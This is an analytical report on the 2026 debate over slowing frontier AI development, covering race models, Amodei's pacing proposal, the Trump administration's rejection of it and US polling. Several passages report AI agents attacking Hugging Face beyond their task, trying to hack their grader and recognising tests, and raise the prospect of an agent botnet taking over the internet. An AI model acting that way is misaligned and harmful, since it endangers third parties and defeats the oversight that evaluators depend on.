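Suppose no team knows any team's ability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), which every team ends up choosing. If μ is at least *en*, no team gains by cutting safety, and all teams choose complete safety.

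With two bitter enemies and μ = 1, both teams choose a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time and its expected payoff would double. But either team could then gain by cutting its own safety a little, so neither would maintain complete safety without an agreement.

The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for different settings:

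| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of ability (μ) | No team knows any ability | Each knows only its own | All know every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer. So does a larger μ, meaning that ability matters more relative to risk-taking, because a team then gains relatively little by cutting corners. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. In that case weak teams take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams.

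The surprising result is that information about rivals' progress increases the danger. A leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut back on safety to stay in front, while one that knows it is far ahead can be careful. This gives some support to people who want a large American lead, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted to use that lead to slow down at the most dangerous point. It also suggests that the danger is greater when two countries' models are only months apart.

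The model does not include a regulator, but it implies that requiring every team to meet a minimum level of safety would stop them from undercutting one another. If only one team had to meet it, the others would be more likely to win. An American law would bind China's developers weakly at best, but it would bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI equally, and they are also racing one another.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once, without watching the others. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can observe each other over time. It assumes that the risk of disaster comes from advancing the technology, so a company that stops can keep earning money from what it has already built without adding to the risk. Once the risk is high enough compared with the profit from going further, each company wants to stop if the other does.

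If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop if the other had just stopped. Both may carry on until disaster is certain if they find out too slowly, or if each thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. Knowing that a rival has stopped makes the race in this model safer, even though knowing a rival's ability makes the race in the older model more dangerous. So inspections that confirm a pause could help even if publishing test scores made the competition fiercer. Faster detection is not always better, though, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

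### Weighing a rule

A simple test combines the arguments about delay and security. Let *a* be the amount by which a rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and *A* the harm the catastrophe would do. Let *b* be the amount by which the rule raises the chance of losing a lead, and *B* the value of that lead. The rule is worth having if *a* × *A* is greater than *b* × *B*.

Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points (*a* = 0.02) and raises the chance of losing the lead by five (*b* = 0.05). If the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, the rule prevents 2 units of expected harm. If the lead is worth 20 units, the rule's expected loss is 1 unit, so the rule is worth adopting. If the lead is worth 60, the expected loss is 3 units, so it is not. The benefit and the loss are equal when the lead is worth 40. People who agree on the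 risks and on the harm a catastrophe would do can therefore disagree about the rule because they value the lead differently.

The value of *B* depends on whether a lead can become a decisive advantage. Someone who expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world will estimate *B* as enormous, while someone who expects China to steal or copy each model within months will estimate it as small.

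*b* depends mostly on the type of rule. It should be close to zero for a published safety plan and higher for a licence, especially one without a deadline. *b* also depends on how short the lead is and on whether slowing American companies slows Chinese ones too. If customers and officials adopt tested models more readily, as Jake Sullivan argued, *b* could be negative.

People disagree about *A* because they have different catastrophes in mind. California's law sets its threshold at $1 billion in damage, while Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. If the catastrophe could be human extinction, *A* may be larger than any plausible *B*, because no country would survive to benefit from its lead.

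A very large *A* doesn't settle the matter, because *a* may be tiny. The size of *a* depends on how dangerous frontier models are, whether the rule would change how companies behave, and whether someone else would cause the same catastrophe anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which rivals race no matter how large the shared disaster would be. A government that expects China to build the same dangerous system a few months later will think its restraint achieves little, unless that restraint changes what China does.

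Even a rule that barely slows developers has to pass the test. Suppose a reporting duty raises the chance of losing the lead by only a tenth of a percentage point. If the lead is worth 60 units and a catastrophe does 100 units of harm, the duty passes if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.06 points. That is a small reduction, but a safety plan that nobody reads might not achieve it. A licence has to reduce the risk by more, and its design could decide whether it passes. In the example where the rule failed by 2 to 3, a firm deadline for the regulator that cut *b*, the added chance of losing the lead, from 0.05 to 0.03 would let the rule pass by 2 to 1.8.

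## September 2026: AI companies ask for a slowdown and the President refuses

A company that would like to spend longer on safety may race anyway because its competitors do. In late July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies made this point about their own industry in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wanted the option because their employers believed they were close to automating AI research, and competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

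The signatories included Dario Amodei, four of his Anthropic co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. The statement is good evidence that many people inside the companies were worried, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on a policy. Hadas Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed being able to slow down, while Meta declined to comment.

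Over the summer, models from several companies broke into outside computer systems during tests. In the most serious case, a group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026) reports that some people on X suspected Coxon's posts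 were a publicity campaign for stricter regulation, but that there was no independent evidence that a political group or funder had organised them.

Hubinger's 10% is one person's estimate, and nobody has a reliable way to check it. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. This second statement deserves more weight than the estimate because it describes the state of work that Hubinger leads.

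### What Amodei proposed

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) four days after Coxon resigned. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because models were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the good of the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

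The attack did little damage, but Amodei thought that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do a great deal. He worried that within six to 12 months (March to September 2027), such a group might take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He gave no probability, and his worry assumed that developers would make their agents more capable without making them better behaved.

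Amodei had seen little sense in a pause when people proposed one in 2023. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers would have had nothing useful to study during the pause. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026 models misbehaved in ways researchers could study, and he believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

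Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so the evaluators could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of the other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law hindered this. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps did not have to happen in that order.

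Amodei insisted that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. But he did not name a speed, and it is not obvious how anyone would measure one. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion of the essay, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he preferred the word "pacing" to "pause". A government could limit the computing power companies use, but according to Aditya Sinha's opinion article *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei conceded that companies might find ways around limits on inputs.

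Amodei and Trump agreed on China more than their supporters might have expected. Amodei wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", and asked officials to stop selling advanced chips to China, crack down on chip smuggling and prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that Trump's record was softer on all three. His administration had approved chip sales, had not punished Chinese companies for systematic distillation and had so far avoided the harshest measures against smuggling through Southeast Asia.

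Amodei also wanted to negotiate with Beijing. He described four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level in between was a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. Sinha makes a good objection that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Evaluators inside Chinese companies might solve the problem, but Beijing would have to let them in.

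The essay also called for China to cooperate while calling for Washington to hold China back. China's Foreign Ministry responded by calling for cooperation instead of confrontation and rejecting attempts to curb China's technology, and the state-backed newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of a "Cold War" mentality, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) made a similar complaint in the United States after Amodei told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China".

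Amodei would answer that America can slow down safely only if China cannot use the time to overtake it. But Sinha cites a mathematical model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a country that is behind stops racing when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when its supply of chips falls. By Sinha's count, Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing.

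### How far his competitors agreed

Sam Altman went furthest, writing on X that he agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The Straits Times reported in *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China* that he had told his staff that same week that the company was considering slowing down and hoped its rivals would do the same.

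Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but he seems to have agreed to less than Amodei proposed. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This would make it harder for criminals to misuse a new model, but it wouldn't address either of Amodei's reasons for alarm, since companies use their unreleased models to build the next ones, and one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack had not been released.

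Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had proposed compulsory testing in July, supported the proposal, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that he agreed. None of these executives said how much slower they were willing to go. Sinha says they gave up nothing by endorsing the proposal, which is slightly unfair to Altman, because letting outsiders watch a company train its models is a real concession.

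Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, questioned the motives behind the call for pacing, though he also thought current models could favour attackers over defenders.

### Trump's answers

Trump had given his view before Amodei published anything. On 10 September, reporters asked whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, according to The Straits Times. His concern was that America would be in "a very bad position" if it did not win. He put the American lead at about a year, which is longer than most measurements of it. A longer lead would make slowing down safer, but Trump did not draw that conclusion.

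In Ireland on 13 September, he answered that whoever wins AI wins, a line that became his slogan. He conceded that some guardrails were possible but named none. The next day he took a harder tone, writing on Truth Social, his social network, that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

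The claim about a smart president has some merit. Officials needed only hours in June to get Anthropic's best models withdrawn, and a president willing to do that again could stop a dangerous model faster than most regulators could. But a president can act only on what he knows. OpenAI's researchers did not notice while their models were attacking Hugging Face, and no federal law requires a developer to report such an attack. This safeguard also depends on the next president's judgement. Leicht and Singer observed that week in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with the speed of AI.

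Trump also doubted the executives' sincerity. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". As Sinha notes, the economist George Stigler gave the standard answer about 50 years ago when he argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. Executives who ask for it may therefore well expect to profit. Sacks takes this view of Amodei, which contradicts Trump's view because strict rules can't both bankrupt Anthropic and protect it from competition.

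Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, was more sympathetic to Trump. On 14 September, Trump phoned him while he was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles, and they talked for five minutes in front of the audience. "It's a hoax," Trump said of the warnings, according to The Straits Times, and "the robots are not going to be taking over the world". Huang considers the dangers overblown. He had an obvious interest in saying so, since a slower industry might buy fewer of Nvidia's chips. But Amodei's motives can be questioned in the same way, and doubts about motives don't settle whether an AI agent could take over the internet.

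Altman replied indirectly to Trump by suggesting that a slowdown could win the President the Nobel Peace Prize, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### Sacks's case against a coordinated slowdown

David Sacks wrote the most substantial reply. Townhall (2026), a conservative website that shares his suspicions, quotes his post of 13 September at length. He began by telling Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". He argued that their companies could slow down without anyone's permission, because they had a duopoly on the best models and, by their own account, a growing lead. He wrote that demanding their favourite regulations first would look like "blackmail".

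Companies sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to improve its security, after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, in a post reproduced by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Both delays were short, and 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains why a longer one is unlikely. Each week a company waits, a rival can release a better model and take its customers, investors and best researchers. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have allowed for this pressure by letting the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. After the pause, outside testers told OpenAI that they could not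 tell whether Astra was safe, but the company released it anyway. The model had recognised about half of the time that it was being tested.

Sacks could reply that this problem is manageable when only two companies matter, since each can watch the other. But Anthropic and OpenAI would not remain the only two if they stopped for a year, because Google, xAI and Meta could use that time to catch up, and a rule that bound only the two leaders would not prevent that.

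#### Cartels and regulatory capture

Competitors who agree to limit what they produce usually break antitrust law, so Amodei wanted the government to let AI companies agree on limits to the pace of progress. Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". In the same post, he advised them to agree with each other not to build superintelligence. Two dominant companies that made such an agreement would be taking the legal risk he said they were inventing. They would face less legal risk if each decided separately, but then neither could count on the other to hold back.

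Writers with very different politics share his fear of a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would put new companies that cannot afford to comply out of business, and that the real targets may be the open models that threaten Anthropic's business in the long run. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, although it also proposes a way for companies to hold talks about safety. Amodei himself supplied some of the best evidence for this suspicion. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which resembles a cartel's aim of producing less without its members losing their place in the market.

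Congress could write an exemption that covers only agreements on safety standards, excludes prices and customers, and requires officials to attend the talks. It could also avoid the problem by passing a law that binds every frontier company, since the companies would then not need an agreement among themselves. Amodei called regulation of this sort "the most effective method of pacing". Sacks opposes it as regulatory capture.

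The timing of the proposal makes his suspicion reasonable. Anthropic was at or near the top of the industry and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. Sinha argues that if companies need a certificate for each new ability, the rules will tend to preserve the ranking that existed when they began.

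The parts of Amodei's plan would affect competitors differently. An expensive licence protects the companies that already have one. A limit on how fast the best models may improve would bind the leaders first and let others catch up, so a leader that only wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to propose it. Evaluators would be a burden for small companies, though lawmakers could exempt them, as California did from most of its duties. Sinha also questions the regulatory capture argument because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, and companies do not usually capture a government that is punishing them. This is only partly reassuring, since rules can outlast an administration and the next one might view Anthropic more favourably.

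Karpf distrusts companies that want to police themselves, but also thinks the present race among a few unregulated companies is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". A person can believe everything Sacks says about Amodei's motives and conclude that Congress should write the rules without Amodei's help.

#### Liability

Sacks also argued that AI companies already have good reasons to be careful. If one of their products enabled a seriously damaging cyberattack, the victims could sue. Customers also avoid models that behave unpredictably, so after the Hugging Face attack it was "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability.

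The point about customers is true of an agent that deletes its owner's files. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed a third party that wasn't a customer, and customers may not care what an agent does to strangers as long as it finishes the job. Lawsuits cover this case better, because strangers can sue too. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and the threat of one gives a company no reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay for. Sinha reports that investors expected Anthropic's share sale to value it at more than $2 trillion, so on paper it could have paid even for the damage from the botnet that Amodei described. Its value would probably have collapsed before the case reached a court, though. And nobody could collect damages after the kind of catastrophe that Coxon and Hubinger fear.

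Liability would also be more effective if the industry accepted it, but Google and other developers had lobbied against it. Sacks's argument depends on courts holding developers responsible for what their agents do, so it gets weaker with each exemption the industry obtains.

#### The evaluators

Sacks described METR, the research group that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, as "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that part of its funding came from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. Anthropic later also hired the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years.

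These are real conflicts of interest. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was harsh, but it concerned OpenAI, so it doesn't show how METR would treat Anthropic. An evaluator that earns about $200 million a year from a company has an even clearer reason to please it. Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sinha replies that bank examiners work for the government, whereas Amodei's evaluators would work under contract to the companies they examine, and those companies would keep a "narrow" right to remove material from the evaluators' reports.

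The objection is a strong argument against relying on evaluators the companies choose, but not against evaluation itself. Congress could pay government examiners to do the work, or copy the Illinois law's rules on auditors' independence. Amodei wanted the government to make the arrangement formal and permanent.

#### China

Sacks wrote, "China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, as you know." The Straits Times reports that the Chinese government did reject any suggestion of a slowdown, even while warning that people could use AI to threaten China's political system and infrastructure.

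Amodei had not assumed that China would join. His first two steps need only American companies and their allies, and he hoped that export controls and action against distillation would preserve the American lead. But he wanted an extra year or two, and the best American models are only six or seven months ahead. If China kept its present speed, America would lose its lead well before the extra time was up. His plan therefore works only if having fewer chips and fewer American models to learn from slows Chinese developers as well, or if America accepts a much shorter delay. There is some evidence that Chinese progress depends on American releases, but relying on this for two years would be risky.

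This is Sacks's best argument, and it concerns how long a slowdown should last. It is a weak objection to a pause of a few weeks, or to embedded evaluators, who need not delay anything.

### Disagreement in the administration and in Congress

Trump's advisers were less united than his posts suggested. People familiar with their discussions told The Straits Times that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, wanted stronger protections, while Michael Kratsios and Sacks agreed with the industry that regulation could stifle innovation. They had been arguing since April, when Anthropic warned about Mythos. Early drafts of the June order would have required companies to share their models before release.

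JD Vance's position had changed the most since his speech in Paris. Before the June order, he was one of the officials who suggested using the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to impose reporting requirements, to make AI companies disclose information and work with national security agencies.

Bessent firmly believed in the race with China and said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". He had still helped to plan an independent body that would vet models for safety, because the heads of large banks had told him how exposed they might be to AI-assisted hacking. He and another official who feared China had therefore reached opposite conclusions about a regulator. Sinha writes that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company killed the plan in August by telephoning Trump and arguing that it would entrench the three leading developers, but the Straits Times described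 it in September as still being drafted.

Congress did very little. Speaker Mike Johnson, who had warned against rushing to regulate, said the companies had "an obvious corporate responsibility" to make sure their products were safe. This is close to Sacks's position, since it leaves the decision with the companies. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, said Republicans had "abdicated their responsibility to protect the American people" and promised Democrats would "lean in aggressively", but he did not offer a specific bill.

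On 3 September, before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. According to ASCII.jp, the bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set safety standards and a review system. It went far beyond what Amodei wanted, and Sacks used it as his example of an unintelligent debate, summing it up as "shut it all down".

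The House went into recess on 17 September and was not due back until after the elections on 3 November. Trump could also veto any bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so even a Democratic victory would not have guaranteed a law.

### The United Nations and the summit with Xi

Trump repeated his refusal at the United Nations General Assembly later that month, where he rejected a "globalist scheme" for AI. That phrase would fit a plan for a world regulator much better than it fits Amodei's proposal, because American companies and Congress could carry out the proposal's first two steps without a treaty.

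Ashley Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, an opinion column published on 25 September, that the White House and its allies were isolated in insisting that American AI must accelerate without government ground rules. She contrasted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi Jinping's position. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because Beijing was no more willing than Trump to slow its own developers. China wanted a say in the world's rules, spoke often of international cooperation and had updated its AI safety framework on 14 September, but the new safeguards were not meant to hold back companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai.

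That left little room for a large agreement when Xi came to Washington for a summit with Trump on 24 September. AI safety was high on the agenda, and the White House had reportedly invited Altman, but not Amodei, to the state dinner. The Straits Times thought a substantive agreement was unlikely because each side wanted technological superiority. It considered narrow cooperation more likely, for example on monitoring cyberattacks. Attacks by AI agents are a promising subject for cooperation because both countries have banks and power grids to protect, and neither would have to give up a model.

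Trade also limited what Trump could do about the Chinese half of Amodei's plan. In a 2025 truce, Beijing guaranteed supplies of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones, in return for lower tariffs. Before the summit, officials were likely to extend the truce. Kyle Chan told NDTV that Washington had to "tread carefully" because China could restrict those supplies again, and that American data centres also depend on Chinese components. Tighter chip controls and penalties for distillation might have protected the American lead during a slowdown, but they could also have left American companies without the parts they needed to build data centres.

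## Public distrust of AI and opposition to data centres before the election

In September 2026 Trump complained of a conspiracy "against AI and Data Centers", treating two kinds of opposition as one. Polls from the year before the November election suggest that they had largely separate causes. Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast and wanted more regulation, and those opinions changed slowly. Opposition to local data centres grew very quickly, and opponents mostly cited water, noise and electricity bills.

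### What people thought of AI

The AP-NORC Center (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, about two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The September warnings probably did little to produce this result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* had already reported almost the same figure, 63%, for February, even though Pew offered an unsure option, which 16% chose. In May an Economist/YouGov poll found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

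People can think AI is moving too fast without fearing that it will escape human control. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 69% expected AI to be bad for privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% for children's safety online and 58% for jobs.

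More Americans think AI does more harm than good than think the opposite, but whether they are a majority depends on the answers a pollster offers. *Poll* (Smith, 2026) reports that 57% of registered voters told NBC News in March that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 34% said the opposite. In June and July, Annenberg asked 1,320 adults how AI would affect the country over ten years, and offered the option that good and bad effects would be equal. Only 39% chose a negative effect, about twice the 18% who chose a positive one, and 35% chose "equal".

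Support for regulation was broad. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found in October that 66% wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% too much. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that nearly eight in ten voters told Fox News in May that federal action on AI rules was extremely or very urgent.

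These questions don't show which rules people had in mind. A parent who wants limits on chatbots for children and an engineer who wants audits of frontier models would both support "more regulation". The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is more specific. The institute, which supports stricter rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for national security testing of the most capable models to 78% for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. The top figure makes the institute's case look stronger than it is, because few people like the sound of "no regulation". A more useful result is that voters preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme eight days before the survey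 began.

The institute's numbers warrant some caution because it used online panels that people choose to join. It found that concern about AI rose steeply with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and older, while AP-NORC and Annenberg both found that young adults were more worried than older ones. The questions differed, but a disagreement that large suggests that the panel's younger members may not be typical. The overall majorities seem more reliable, because other pollsters also found majorities for regulation.

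### Putting China in the question

Much of the polling on AI safety and speed does not mention China. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. Respondents who thought slower development would give China the lead might have answered differently if the question had mentioned China.

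A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, conducted from 12 to 15 December 2025, did mention China. Eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development "to stay ahead of countries like China", according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. This is a fairer test, but the poll did not ask whether the majority would still prefer careful development if it meant falling behind.

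The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead over China as a result, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. The firm had found a similar majority in March 2025, when it asked about rules that would make American companies less competitive. In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute and YouGov presented the "better us than China" argument to 1,118 Americans in five wordings, and most respondents rejected it each time, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*.

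People also want to beat China, and polls that ask only about that find large majorities too. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports a "resounding yes" from 2,000 Americans on whether AI is a contest their country must win. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which the technology trade group commissioned from Morning Consult, surveyed 1,978 registered voters in November 2025. It found that 69% would be very or somewhat concerned if adversaries like China were winning, though only 33% would be very concerned.

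American leadership in AI gets less support when polls ask people how important it is. In June 2026, 43% of the 3,488 adults in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) said it was extremely or very important for America to lead the world in AI, and another 34% said it was somewhat important. In AP-NORC's September poll, slightly fewer than half gave high importance to competing with China, far fewer than did so for human control.

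Some people hold both views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, days after Trump rejected a slowdown. Most thought America had to develop AI faster than China, but the general preference was to slow AI down without stopping it. Both are possible if China slows down too, or if the American lead is long enough to give up some of it to work on safety. Otherwise voters would have to choose, and the Change Research polls suggest that most would give up the lead.

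An opponent of regulation can fairly reply that respondents lose nothing by telling a pollster they would give up the lead, and that pollsters didn't explain in any of these questions what losing it would involve. The polls are good evidence of what people value, but they can't show whether safety rules would make America lose its lead. Most respondents probably don't know how large that lead is. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12% thought America was, although the best models were American. Seven months earlier, 48% of TechNet's respondents had put America ahead and 25% had put China ahead. Chinese models had been catching up between the two surveys, and Pew also let people answer that the countries were equal.

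Polls about state laws need the same care. TechNet asked voters to choose between a single national policy on AI development and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", and 71% chose the national policy. That rose to 75% after a series of questions about the harm that fragmented rules might do to start-ups and national security. When the AI Policy Institute offered more choices, only 16% would have barred states from regulating AI, 50% would have let them regulate until Congress passed a law, and 20% would have let them go on setting their own rules. The two results are largely compatible, since most people would like a single set of federal rules but few want to stop states from regulating while there isn't one, as the ten-year moratorium would have done.

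### Party differences

Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. About three-quarters of Democrats in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. But majorities of both parties wanted more regulation. Republicans cared more than Democrats about leading the world in AI. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that campaigns for tighter rules, is the source for the party split on Gallup's question.

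| View | Poll | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 68% | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025, via Public Citizen | 80% | 88% | 79% | 79% |
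| Extremely or very important that America leads in AI | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 43% | 34% | Counted with the party they lean to | 54% |

Neither party had won the public's trust on AI. In September, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of it, but about four in ten trusted neither party on the issue. A New York Times/Siena poll that month even gave Republicans a small edge over Democrats (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). AI still ranked below inflation and the economy among the issues Navigator's respondents wanted Washington to address. A Republican who agreed with most voters about regulation and disagreed with Trump had little reason to change parties over AI.

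### Why people opposed data centres

A large data centre uses a lot of land and electricity, and may need a lot of water for cooling. Its noise, power lines and demand for water affect the people who live nearby, while its users can be anywhere in the world.

In an August 2025 poll for the research service Heatmap Pro, 43% of Americans supported a data centre near their community and 42% opposed it. A year later support had fallen to 15% and opposition had risen to 75%, with 61% strongly opposed, according to *Local Data Centers Face Opposition, New Surveys Show*.

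Other polls put opposition somewhat lower. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten adults in a March 2026 Gallup poll opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% of all adults who were strongly opposed. Annenberg's figure for June and July was 61%. Annenberg let respondents answer "neither support nor oppose", and a quarter did, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Its question did not mention AI, though the rest of the survey did.

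People gave several reasons. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, compares two Pew surveys, the second of 10,548 adults between 20 July and 9 August. The share who thought data centres mostly bad rose on every subject Pew asked about:

| Mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
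| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

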